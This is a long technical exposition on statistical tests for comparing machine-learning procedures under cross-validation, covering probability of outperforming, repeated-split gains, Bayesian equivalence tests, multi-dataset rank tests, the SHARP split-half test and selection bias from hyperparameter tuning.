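The ideal experiment repeats the hyperparameter search in every run, because tuning is part of the learning procedure. With 200 trials per search, 100 runs take about 20,000 trainings. Tuning once and reusing the settings in all 100 runs takes about 300. In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, the ideal version took 1,070 hours of computing, and tuning once took 21.

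The drawback of the cheap version is that its 100 runs share one set of settings, so their results are correlated. By the variance formula for correlated splits, the error of their average then stops shrinking at some point. How soon it stops depends on what else changes between runs:

| What changes from run to run | What 100 cheap runs are worth, in full repetitions |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 at best |
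| Data split only | 2 to 10 |
| Everything except the settings | 2 to 100 |

The method in the first row is common in deep learning. Training a network 100 times and changing only the starting weights gives about as much information as running the full experiment twice. Changing the data split, the order of the examples and the other random choices as well takes no extra computing, so there is little reason not to do it. The range in the last row is wide, though, and an analyst who has tuned only once can't tell which end applies.

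### How often one procedure beats another

To summarize the runs, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend the probability of outperforming, written $P(A>B)$. This is the probability that A scores higher than B in one run of the experiment, when the data split and the other random choices vary. With $k$ paired runs, the estimate is the share that A wins:

$$P(A>B) \approx \frac{\text{number of runs in which A beats B}}{k}.$$

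Suppose the laboratory does 29 paired runs and A wins 22 of them, or 76%. A paired bootstrap over the 29 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.90. The recommended rule has three outcomes:

- If the lower end is 0.5 or less, chance could explain the result, and the analyst draws no conclusion.
- If the upper end is 0.75 or less, any advantage is too unreliable to matter.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end above 0.75, the analyst concludes that A is better.

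The laboratory would therefore conclude that A is better. The threshold of 0.75 is a convention that Bouthillier and colleagues chose because it separated benchmark noise from published improvements on their five tasks.

The number 29 comes from a formula that Gottfried Noether published in 1987 for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each of $N$ runs of A with every one of $N$ runs of B. If the procedures are equally good, the share of these comparisons that A wins has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{6N}$. A test with 5% false positives needs a share 1.645 standard errors above one half. To miss a true probability of $\gamma$ only 5% of the time, $\gamma$ must lie another 1.645 standard errors higher. So

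$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645+1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma-0.5)}\right)^2,$$

which for $\gamma = 0.75$ is $(3.29/0.612)^2 = 28.9$, or 29 runs of each procedure. A threshold of 0.6 would take 181 runs and one of 0.55 would take 722.

This is somewhat optimistic for the estimate they recommend, which makes one comparison per pair instead of comparing every run with every other. Its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{4N}$. With 29 pairs, A must win at least 20 for the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.5. If A's true probability of winning a pair is 0.75, this happens 83% of the time, so the analyst misses the difference 17% of the time instead of 5%. Reducing that to 5% takes 40 to 50 pairs.

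Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule in simulations based on the variances they had measured. They compared it with the common practice of declaring a winner when its lead exceeds a fixed threshold, here set to the size of a typical published improvement. With a single run of each procedure, the fixed threshold gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false positives to below 5% but raised misses to about 90%. The rule based on the probability of outperforming gave about 5% false positives and 30% misses, and it still controlled errors well when the runs shared one set of tuned settings.

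#### What the probability leaves out

The probability of outperforming doesn't measure the size of a gain. If A beats B by a hundredth of a point in every run, $P(A>B)$ is 1. The probability also depends on how many examples each run tests. If A's true lead is one point and exactly one of the two models is correct on 15% of examples, A comes out ahead about 56% of the time when each run tests 30 examples (counting ties as half) and about 92% of the time when each run tests 3,000. A probability of 0.75 can therefore correspond to different average gains on different benchmarks, and it is hard to interpret unless the average gain is also reported.

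A procedure can also win often and be worse on average. In the junk-mail example, A beats B on exactly half of the mailboxes, so its probability of winning is 0.5, although B's filters are two points more accurate on average. Eve and colleagues found a real case when they trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, usually by a little, but it occasionally failed to learn at all, so BERT had the slightly better average. BERT came first in 24% of the repetitions when they used a single split, and in 56% when they averaged over 20 splits.

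Which ranking matters depends on how the model will be used. A team that trains one model and checks it before release can discard a failed run, so it may prefer XLM-RoBERTa. The junk-mail company retrains its filters without human supervision, so it should care about the average.

A more basic problem is that all 29 runs use the same 300 cells, but the bootstrap interval treats the runs as independent. If the differences have a between-fold correlation of 0.1 and the procedures are equally good, A and B each have about a 14% chance of winning 20 or more of the 29 runs, compared with 3% for independent runs. The simulations of Bouthillier and colleagues don't include this problem, because they define true performance as the average over all possible splits of the data set in hand. The interval is valid for that average but too narrow for an average over new data sets, and more runs make it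 even narrower.

### What more splits of the same data buy

Repetition adds no data, but it may still help after every example has been in a test set. Eve and colleagues measured when it stops helping. They used the sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be for its score to be as steady as the average over $K$ splits. A gain of 5 means that the average over $K$ splits is as steady as the score from one split with five times as many test examples.

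To measure this, they had to know almost exactly how good each trained model was, so they used sources with far more data than a typical study has. In the main simulation, each study set had 1,000 training and 250 test examples per split, and they used another 100,000 examples to measure each model's true performance. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, with up to 200 random splits each time.

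After 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, 4.9 for a method that averages many randomized decision trees, 10 for a small neural network, and 15 for ridge regression on randomly generated features. In the last case, the average varied as little as a single test on 3,750 examples would, although the whole study set had only 1,250. In experiments on real data, with four image networks trained to find cancer in patches of lymph-node scans and three language models trained to rate Yelp reviews, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits.

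Gains above 5 look impossible at first, because five test sets of 250 already use up all 1,250 examples. The explanation is that models trained on different splits make different mistakes. Suppose cell 5 is a borderline case that half of the models get wrong. Testing one model on it gives a noisy result, and testing 20 models gives a much better estimate of how the procedure handles it. The approximate formula is

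$$G_K \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega},$$

where $\omega$ is the fraction of the data in each test set times the correlation between two models' losses on examples that both were tested on. If all models make the same mistakes, the correlation is 1 and $\omega$ is 0.2. The formula then gives 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200, close to the 4.1 and 4.8 measured for ridge regression. With a correlation of 0.3 it gives 9.3 and 15.5.

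#### When to stop

Eve and colleagues also base their rule for stopping early on $\omega$, which they call the redundancy. To estimate it after three splits, the analyst finds the examples that two splits both tested, correlates the two models' losses on them, averages over the pairs of splits, and multiplies by the test fraction. If the estimate is high, further splits will mostly repeat the earlier results, and the analyst can stop. If it is low, more splits may be worth the computation. An estimate from five splits is about a third less noisy than one from three.

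They checked the rule on 243 simulated configurations set aside in advance. Redundancy measured after three splits had a correlation of −0.65 with the logarithm of the gain after 200 splits, and redundancy measured after five splits had a correlation of −0.73. No run in the top third of redundancy reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. The rule is therefore good at identifying cases where more splits would be a waste of computing, but less good at predicting exactly how much more splits will help. It works only for metrics that score each example separately, which excludes the AUC.

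Retraining on a fixed split is a poor substitute for repeating the whole experiment. It averages out the mistakes that change between training runs, but the test set keeps the same easy and hard examples. If the algorithm is deterministic, retraining gives no improvement (a gain factor of exactly 1).

The sample gain describes how precisely cross-validation measures the performance of the models it trained. It leaves out how much the procedure's true performance would change with another training set, so a gain of 15 doesn't mean the laboratory has 15 times as much evidence about the procedure. Eve and colleagues found that averaging over several splits ranked two procedures correctly more often than a single split did. A significance test within one cross-validation run detected the same differences far less often, and more splits didn't change that.

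### Differences too small to matter

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Partly for this reason, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue in *Time for a Change* that machine learning should give up null-hypothesis tests. No two classifiers are exactly equally accurate, they write, so the null hypothesis is practically always false and a test with enough data will always reject it. Such a test also cannot show that two classifiers are equivalent.

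For a single data set, Benavoli and colleagues instead use the Bayesian correlated t-test. It is based on the same fold differences as the corrected t-test and the same guess, from Nadeau and Bengio, about their correlation. The analyst chooses a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the true lead $\mu$ before seeing the data. Benavoli and colleagues choose a prior that treats all leads as equally plausible. With this prior, the distribution of $\mu$ after seeing $J$ differences is a t-distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom, centered on the observed mean $\bar d$, with the standard error of the corrected t-test as its scale.

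The analyst then chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. A suggested range for accuracy is one percentage point in either direction. The analysis gives the probability that A is better by more than one point, that the two are practically equivalent, and that B is better by more than one point.

In the earlier example of five repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the 50 differences had a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 4.0, so the scale is 1.45 points. The three probabilities are about 85%, 14% and 1%. The corrected t-test gave a p-value of 0.09 on the same data, which most analysts would report as no significant difference. The Bayesian result is more useful to someone who must choose now, since B is very unlikely to be much better. However, 85% is below the 95% threshold that Benavoli and colleagues suggest for an automatic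 decision, which treats a wrong decision as 20 times as bad as no decision.

They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets, which gave 540 comparisons:

| Corrected t-test | Practical difference | Practical equivalence | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

One of the six data sets in the middle of the first row is about hepatitis. On it, the average difference between two versions of the naive Bayes classifier was 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.048, and the probability that they differed by less than one point was almost 100%. On a data set about squash, one version led by 5.6 points, with a p-value of 0.30. The probability that this version was better by more than a point was 79%, and the probability that it was worse by more than a point was 13%.

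The two methods are more similar than the debate about them might suggest. With this prior, the Bayesian calculation uses exactly the same distribution as the corrected t-test, and analysts can also compare an ordinary confidence interval with a one-point region. The improvement is the region, because to set it the analyst must decide what size of difference matters. One point matters far more when both models are 99.5% accurate than when they are 60% accurate.

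The Bayesian test's probabilities will also be wrong if the guessed correlation is wrong. A prior that makes a 30-point lead as plausible as a one-point lead will tend to overstate leads in a field where most improvements are small.

### When a data set counts as one observation

None of the methods so far can support a claim that A is the better procedure in general. The laboratory would need to compare the procedures on other data sets, and each data set would count as a single observation however many folds it had. How to compare procedures across data sets is Dietterich's ninth question, which he left for future research. Many researchers still use the answer given in Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006).

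The analyst runs cross-validation on each data set only to get a reliable score for each procedure. The test uses the variation between data sets, so if these are independent, the overlap between folds does not matter. Demšar notes that this makes the statistics simpler than for one data set.

Results from several data sets can be strong evidence together even when none is significant alone. Suppose model A beats model B on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of those results, but it can't plausibly explain all 1,000. Demšar used this example to argue against counting only the significant wins, which throws away most of the information.

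#### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

To compare two procedures, Demšar recommends the test Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945. The analyst takes the difference on each data set and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with the smallest ranked 1. The test then compares the sum of the ranks where A won with the sum where B won, splitting the ranks of exact ties evenly between the two sums.

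The worked example compares a decision-tree program with a version that tunes the minimum leaf size. On 14 data sets, the tuned version had the higher AUC ten times and the lower AUC twice, with two ties. The ranks of the AUC differences add up to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the other. The smaller sum, 12, is below the 5% critical value of 21 for 14 data sets, so the improvement from tuning is significant.

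Ranks make sense here because a two-point lead may not mean the same thing on different tasks, and because one extreme result can't dominate the outcome. A paired t-test across data sets lacks both advantages, and it also assumes normally distributed differences when there are fewer than about 30 data sets. Demšar compared the tests on 1,000 random selections of ten data sets from a collection of 40. The Wilcoxon test gave lower p-values than the t-test and found significant differences more often in almost all cases.

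#### The Friedman test

For more than two procedures, the analyst can use the Friedman test, which ranks all of them on each data set and asks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With $k$ procedures, $N$ data sets and average ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

Four versions of the decision-tree program had average ranks of 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96 across 14 data sets, which gives a Friedman statistic of 9.28. The Iman–Davenport correction, which makes the test less conservative, converts this to 3.69. That is above the 5% cut-off of 2.85, so we reject the hypothesis that all four versions perform equally well.

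Finding out which versions differ takes a further test. The Nemenyi test compares every pair and here requires two average ranks to differ by at least 1.25. The largest gap is 1.18, so the test detects no significant differences. If the analyst had planned in advance to compare only the untuned version with the three others, Holm's method would have shown two of them to be significantly better. The number of comparisons greatly affects power when there are few data sets.

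#### How many data sets are enough

Demšar writes that studies usually have well under 30 data sets and may have as few as five. The Wilcoxon test cannot reach the 5% level with five data sets, just as McNemar's test cannot with five disputed examples. Winning on all six of six data sets gives a p-value of 3%. The usual approximation for the Friedman test needs more than ten data sets and more than five procedures, and smaller studies need exact tables. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers often use only three to five data sets, so for many papers these tests have almost no power.

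Having enough data sets to detect a difference reliably is harder still. Let $D$ be the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across data sets. For 80% power at the 5% level, a paired t-test needs about $7.84/D^2$ data sets, and the Wilcoxon test needs slightly more if the differences are normally distributed. In the 2026 position paper on state-of-the-art claims, Oh reports $D$ for pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. The leaderboard averages ranged from 0.23, which would require roughly 150 tasks, to 0.53, which would require roughly 30. Six of the ten leaderboards had fewer than 30 tasks, and on the two with only eight, less than 10% of the pairs differed significantly by the Wilcoxon test.

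With a large number of data sets, even trivial differences can become statistically significant. Benavoli and colleagues compared two decision-tree programs on 54 data sets. The difference was significant by the Wilcoxon test, but their Bayesian version of the test gave almost 100% probability that the programs were practically equivalent. They also describe a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate true difference and noise level for each data set and treats those differences as draws from one common distribution. Unlike the Wilcoxon test, this model accounts for some data sets giving much more reliable scores than others.

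#### Claims to be the state of the art

Oh argues that calling a model "state of the art" implies more than having the best average score, and that authors rarely check the other implications. For each pair among the top 20 models on a leaderboard (14 on two of them), the paper checks whether the model with the better average has a ratio $D$ above 0.2, wins on more than 60% of tasks, and keeps its lead when any 20% of the tasks are removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series benchmark. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims to be the best are concentrated.

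The failures don't show that the leads are due to luck. If the differences between two models are normally distributed across tasks, a model needs a $D$ of 0.25 to win 60% of tasks and 0.35 to keep its lead without its best 20% of tasks. The last check is the strictest of the three, and a model with a real lead can fail it. For example, a $D$ of 0.3 is too low to pass, but with 57 tasks it gives a $t$ of about 2.3 in a paired t-test, which is significant.

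Oh also found that the failure rate on MMLU was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57, and concluded that more tasks wouldn't solve the problem. But all three checks describe how much the lead varies from task to task, and adding tasks doesn't reduce that variation. More tasks would still make the estimate of the average lead more precise, as long as they weren't near copies of the old ones.

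The checks show whether a model is better on nearly every task or only on average, which matters to anyone who will use it for one task. They need no new experiments, because the scores for each task are already in the results. Oh asks authors to write that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and to report the win rate and the size of the lead alongside it. Reviewers would check whether the wording matches the numbers, and conferences would add the question to their submission checklists, since authors who make modest claims while others don't are at a disadvantage.

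## Whether the dependence between folds can be measured

The corrected t-test uses a guessed value for the correlation between folds because one run of cross-validation doesn't contain enough information to estimate it. The fold differences provide only two statistics, their mean and sample variance, to estimate three unknowns: the true average difference $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single fold difference and the correlation $\rho$. The sample variance estimates only the combination $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$.

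The blood-cell laboratory's ten fold differences had a mean of 1.2 cells and a standard deviation of 1.32. That scatter could come from independent fold differences that vary little, or from fold differences that vary more but share much of their luck:

| If the correlation $\rho$ is | $\sigma$ must be about | Standard error of the mean | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 cells | 0.42 | 2.88 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1.98 |
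| 0.3 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.38 | 0.87 |

The expected scatter is the same in every row, so we can't tell from the ten differences which row is right. But A's lead is significant only in the top row, which is the one the ordinary t-test assumes. The corrected t-test assumes the row for 0.1.

### Why no formula can fix this

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of the variance of a K-fold result is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Nadeau and Bengio had already shown something similar for random splits.

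The proof uses the results on single examples. Let $e_i$ be the loss on example $i$, or the difference between two procedures' losses, with mean $\mu$. There are $n$ examples and $m$ in each fold. Because the order of the examples is arbitrary, only three quantities describe how the results vary together: the variance $v$ of one result, the covariance $w$ of two results in the same fold, and the covariance $b$ of two results in different folds. The variance of the overall average is

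$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n}v + \frac{m-1}{n}w + \frac{n-m}{n}b.$$

An estimator that is unbiased for every distribution has to be a weighted sum of products $e_ie_j$, since terms of any other kind would have expected values that don't match this formula. The expected value of a product is a covariance plus $\mu^2$. So whatever weights the analyst chooses, the estimator has an expected value of the form

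$$a_1(v+\mu^2) + a_2(w+\mu^2) + a_3(b+\mu^2).$$

To match the true variance, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ must equal the three coefficients in the formula above, which add up to 1. But they must add up to 0 for $\mu^2$ to cancel, so no choice of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ meets both conditions.

This problem does not arise when results are independent, because then $w = b = 0$ and the analyst can choose $a_2$ and $a_3$ to make the sum zero. Subtracting the sample mean before squaring does this.

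Bengio and Grandvalet also explain this more intuitively by splitting the $n$ results into uncorrelated parts. The data contain many differences between examples within a fold and several differences between folds, so an analyst can estimate how much each kind varies. But there is only one overall average, and its variance can't be estimated from a single value. Running cross-validation again with new folds doesn't supply a second independent average, because the new one comes from the same 300 cells.

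Even a tiny covariance between folds can matter, because it applies to so many pairs of cells. In the variance of the laboratory's average, the covariance is multiplied by 270/300 and $v$ by only 1/300. If results on cells in different folds had a correlation of 0.004, that variance would be about twice the value used in the pooled interval.

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three components in simulations of linear regression with 30 inputs and ten folds. With clean data, the between-fold part was large for small samples and shrank as the sample grew, because the fitted models became nearly identical. When 5% of the examples were outliers, the between-fold part stayed about as large as the part due to $v$, even with 20 examples per coefficient.

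The theorem concerns estimators that must work for every distribution, so it doesn't rule out the pooled interval for stable comparisons, where the troublesome covariance becomes negligible. It also doesn't rule out deliberately overestimating the variance, or estimating the variance of an experiment small enough to repeat with the available data.

### Two halves that share nothing

Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z test used both of those openings. Someone with 300 cells can't repeat a 300-cell experiment but can run two separate 150-cell experiments. Suppose the laboratory splits its cells at random into two halves and runs a five-fold comparison inside each, so that each model trains on 120 cells and is tested on 30. It does this five times, and counts how many more cells A labels correctly than B in each half:

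| Random halving | One half | Other half | Average | Half the squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | | | 5.5 | 18.5 |

Because the two halves share no cells, half the squared gap between their results estimates the variance of one half's result. The five estimates average 18.5, which gives a standard deviation of 4.3 cells out of 150, or 2.9 points. Dividing A's four-point lead in the full-size cross-validation by 2.9 gives a conservative Z of 1.4, which is not significant.

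Nadeau and Bengio used random splits inside each half instead of folds, but the sizes are the same. They conjecture that results become less variable as training sets grow, which would partly explain why the test is conservative, but much of the effect has a simpler cause. Even without any chance variation from training, an average over 150 cells would have twice the variance of an average over 300, so with many splits in each half the standard error is about 40% too large.

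In most of Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, the squared gaps from different halvings were almost uncorrelated, so averaging more of them steadily improved the estimate. The squared gaps were more correlated in the simulations that compared linear regression with a model that always predicts the mean.

### How the SHARP test works

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, developed this idea into the SHARP test, short for Split-HAlf RePeated. Its main change is to take the lead itself from the halves, so that the estimate and its standard error describe the same experiment. The procedure is:

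1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation for both procedures inside each half, using the same folds for both, and average the fold differences. This gives two independent results, $D_A$ and $D_B$.
3. Repeat with $J$ new random halvings. Results from different halvings share some examples, so they are correlated.
4. Estimate the mean $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ of one half's result, and the correlation $\rho$ between results from different halvings.
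5. Divide the overall average by its standard error and compare the ratio with a normal distribution.

Here $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ describe results from halves, which are not the same quantities as for single folds. Zeng and colleagues show that the overall average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

The halvings supply the missing equation, because half the squared gap within a halving estimates $\sigma^2$ without involving $\rho$. The sample variance of the row averages (5.5, 6, 5, 5 and 6 in the table) has expected value $\sigma^2(\tfrac12-\rho)$, so combining it with the estimate of $\sigma^2$ gives an estimate of $\rho$.

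In the example, the row averages have a sample variance of 0.25. Dividing by 18.5 gives $\tfrac12-\rho = 0.014$, so $\rho$ is about 0.486. The variance of the overall average is then 18.5 × (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.486), or about 9, and the standard error is 3 cells. The lead of 5.5 cells is 1.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

That is the simplest way to solve for the unknowns. Zeng and colleagues tried several methods and chose a score test, which estimates $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ assuming $\mu$ is zero, because it controlled false positives best. They also used far more halvings, with 60 in their main version. Each half is split into five folds, so the test takes 600 training runs per procedure.

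If the choice of training cells had no effect on the models, SHARP's standard error would match the pooled interval's. When the choice does matter, a half that happens to contain cells that suit A will train better A models, which widens the gap between the halves. SHARP's standard error therefore includes the training variation that the pooled interval leaves out.

### A survey of 210 biomedical papers

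To see how often published research ignores the problem, Zeng and colleagues also searched PubMed for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. They found 1,875 that compared the performance of predictive models. More than half (1,008) did not clearly report a significance test or a confidence interval for the comparison.

Most of the other papers were too vague about their method or didn't use results from cross-validation folds. Zeng and colleagues also set aside papers that gave only confidence intervals, which rarely explained how they had computed them, leaving 210. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that treats cross-validated results as independent, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Of the other six, four used the corrected t-test, one used the 5×2 test, and one used a variant of what Zeng and colleagues call the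 empirical test of differences, which counts how often the fold differences change sign.

A language model did the initial screening. In a check of 50 papers, it agreed with human readers on whether a paper reported a significance test or interval for its comparison in only 39 cases, and nearly all its mistakes were papers it wrongly included. The researchers therefore read all 1,197 papers the model had passed at that step and kept 867.

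The share of papers with invalid tests didn't fall over the five years, and it wasn't related to the journal's impact factor, the strictness of its statistical policies, or whether the paper shared its data and code. Zeng and colleagues conclude that researchers don't know about the problem, and say they had made the same mistake in their own earlier work. But with only six exceptions in the sample, these comparisons had little chance of detecting a pattern. The 97% figure is much more reliable, at least for papers that described their tests clearly.

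### False positives in 420 simulated scenarios

To measure how often a test reports a false difference, Zeng and colleagues compared two procedures that they knew to be equally good. They drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 examples from a large data set and made two copies of it. They shuffled the labels of the same share of examples in each copy, choosing the examples independently for each. They then ran the same algorithm with the same folds on both copies and tested every model on the correct labels. Neither copy has an advantage on average, so a valid test should report a difference at most 5% of the time.

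The experiments used data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways, with 10% to 100% of the labels shuffled and hyperparameters set in three ways. This gave 420 scenarios, most with 100 separate samples.

With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test had false-positive rates of about 19%. With 30 repetitions the rate was 77%, and it kept rising toward 100% with more repetitions. The formulas for correlated folds give about the same two rates when the between-fold correlation is 0.13.

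Testing single examples instead of fold averages raised the t-test's false-positive rate on the metabolic data from 24% to 38% with one run of cross-validation, and from 81% to 84% with 30 runs. DeLong's test, which Jafrasteh and colleagues had recommended for pooled predictions, gave false-positive rates of 21% and 77% on the forest data.

These results don't show that the published findings are wrong. Zeng and colleagues write that they "do not claim that 97% of studies contain false positives", since cross-validation still gives a sound estimate of the lead and a large lead can survive a stricter test. Readers can sometimes apply the correction themselves. For one run of ten folds, the corrected $t$ is 0.69 times the ordinary one, so an ordinary $t$ of 5 is still significant. For 30 repetitions, the factor is 0.17, which reduces the same $t$ to 0.85 and makes it no longer significant.

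That check is possible only if a paper gives the number of folds and repetitions and says which numbers went into the test. A hundred repetitions of five-fold cross-validation give 500 fold differences, and a paper might test all 500 or average them within each repetition and test the 100 averages. Using the averages in the corrected t-test gives too many false positives, because the correction assumes the lower correlation between single-fold differences.

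#### Tests that allow for the dependence

The 5×2 test, the empirical test of differences and SHARP all kept false positives at about 5% or below. The corrected t-test, applied to 300 fold differences from repeated cross-validation, had a false-positive rate significantly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with five folds and 44% of those with ten.

Despite the 44%, the corrected test was probably too lenient by only a few percentage points. If the between-fold correlation were 0.13 instead of the assumed 0.1, the test's false-positive rate would be about 9%, and a scenario with that rate and 100 samples would be flagged about four times in ten. The ordinary test, by comparison, was wrong most of the time.

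Zeng and colleagues also ran all the tests under an alternative simulation scheme. The corrected t-test no longer produced too many false positives, but the other conclusions stayed the same.

To measure power, they shuffled the labels in only one copy, so that the models from the clean copy were truly better. SHARP with five folds detected the difference most often, 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 test. The corrected t-test came next, and in the alternative scheme it had about the same power as SHARP. The 95% confidence intervals gave a similar picture:

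| Test | How often its 95% interval contained the true difference |
|---|---|
| Tests that assume independent folds | Far less than 95% |
| Corrected t, five folds | 95% on average, but uneven across scenarios (stable in the alternative scheme) |
| SHARP, five or ten folds | 96% |
| 5×2 t and empirical test of differences | Close to 100%, because the intervals are very wide |

The 12 tests compared did not include Conservative Z, the test most similar to SHARP. Including it would have helped show how much of SHARP's power comes from its better standard error.

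### What SHARP costs

SHARP measures the lead using models trained on less than half of the data. With five folds, the laboratory's models would train on 120 cells, while the model it finally uses will train on all 300. Suppose A is 80% accurate with 120 training cells and 86% with 300, while B is 82% accurate with 120 and 83% with 300. SHARP would favor B, and would still favor B with more halvings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest the corrected t-test when data are scarce. They couldn't run SHARP on samples of 100 handwritten digits, because the test folds were too small to contain every digit.

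Their simulations can't show how serious this is. Two copies with equal amounts of label noise are equally good at every training size, so the false-positive results never include a procedure that catches up with another as the training data grows. The simulations may also overstate SHARP's power, since wrong labels usually do more harm when there are fewer examples, which gives SHARP a larger gap to detect. A fairer trial would include pairs of real algorithms whose ranking changes as the training set grows.

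### Why pooled tests failed here

The false-positive rate of 38% for single-example tests seems to contradict the theory behind the pooled interval. One would expect that rate if the true variance were about five times the variance the test uses. The 84% rate with 30 repetitions doesn't contradict the theory, because that test counted 30 results on the same example as 30 examples, which no theory supports.

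Part of the explanation is that the theory and the simulation concern different quantities. The pooled interval is for the gap between the fitted models, while Zeng and colleagues count a result as false when the average gap over all possible samples and label errors is zero. Suppose the wrong labels in one copy happen to fall on unusual cells, where they do little harm, and those in the other copy fall on typical ones. The same wrong labels are in nearly every training set, so the first copy's models will be better in all ten folds. A test that detects this difference is correct about the ten pairs of models, but it would be wrong to conclude that the procedures differ on average.

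Instability may also contribute. The same algorithm processes both copies and often produces similar predictions from them. Bayle, Janson and Mackey found that the pooled interval can fail in this situation, even for the fitted models. The analysis of the metabolic data also used an algorithm based on randomized decision trees, and the stability theory gives no guarantee for trees.

The published false-positive rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but a new experiment on the same data sets could. The metabolic collection has 53,414 examples, so one could repeatedly draw a sample of 1,000 and measure the true gap between every pair of fitted models on the other 52,414. If the pooled interval contained the average of those gaps in 95% of samples, the conflict would be entirely due to the difference in targets. If it didn't, the theory's conditions would have failed in an ordinary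 application.

### Is the corrected t-test too lenient or too strict?

The other puzzle is that Zeng and colleagues found the corrected t-test too lenient, while the work on repeated splits suggests it should be too strict. With a fifth of the data in each test set, the correction implies that no number of splits can be worth more than a single split with five times as many test examples, but Eve and colleagues measured gains equivalent to up to 15 times as many.

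The correction ignores the influence of the training data, which causes two errors in opposite directions. Models trained on different splits often make different mistakes, so averaging over splits removes more noise than the correction assumes. But if the sample as a whole happens to suit A, every split shares that advantage, so the average is less certain than the correction assumes.

Eve and colleagues measured gains that exclude the chance variation shared by every split, whereas Zeng and colleagues included it. Both results can therefore be right, and whether the corrected test is strict or lenient depends on which error is larger.

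Different targets can't fully explain the disagreement, because Nadeau and Bengio also judged their test over new samples, and the correlations they measured between fold differences were mostly at or below the assumed 0.1. The likely reason is the design of the simulations. Nadeau and Bengio trained two algorithms on the same examples, so an unusual training set could affect both and partly cancel in the difference. Zeng and colleagues gave each copy its own wrong labels, which can't cancel and which stay in place through every fold and repetition. That probably exaggerates the dependence between folds in a comparison of two algorithms. Zeng and colleagues' design may be closer to their main example, which compares blood tests and brain scans as predictors of dementia, where each kind of measurement has its own errors. The corrected test's good result under the alternative scheme also suggests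 that the design matters.

One experiment could address both puzzles. The forest data contain 581,012 examples, enough for 1,000 separate samples of 500, with about 81,000 left over to measure each model's true performance. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of a 5% false-positive rate is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 100 samples, so a true rate of 9% would be easy to distinguish from 5%.

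On every sample, one would compare a pair of noisy copies and a few pairs of real algorithms. To measure the false-positive rate, one would handicap the better algorithm in each pair, as in Dietterich's experiments, setting the handicap separately for the training sizes that SHARP and the other tests use. One would then run the pooled interval, the corrected t-test, conservative Z and SHARP, and check each result against both the gap between the fitted models and the average gap over all samples.

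If the corrected test reported too many differences only for the noisy copies, analysts could keep using it to compare algorithms with little worry. If it also did so for real algorithms, its assumed correlation would need to be higher, and the experiment would show by how much. The pairs without a handicap would show how often SHARP picks the procedure that is worse at full size.

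## How hyperparameter tuning produces significant results that do not generalise

All the tests so far assume that the analyst chose A and B before seeing the scores used in the test. But the developer of a new method often tries dozens of hyperparameter settings, keeps the one with the best score, and then uses that same score to test the method against a baseline. Because the developer picked the score for being high, it overestimates the setting's true performance on average. This overestimate is called selection bias.

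### The best of 50 equal settings

Suppose a developer tries 50 settings of a method and scores each of them on the same 1,000 development examples. All 50 resulting models are exactly 80% accurate over the whole population, so choosing among them gains nothing. Each measured score has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} = 0.0126,$$

or about 1.26 points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.25 on average. If the errors in the 50 scores are independent, the best score will therefore be about 2.25 × 1.26 = 2.8 points too high, and the developer will believe the method is nearly 83% accurate.

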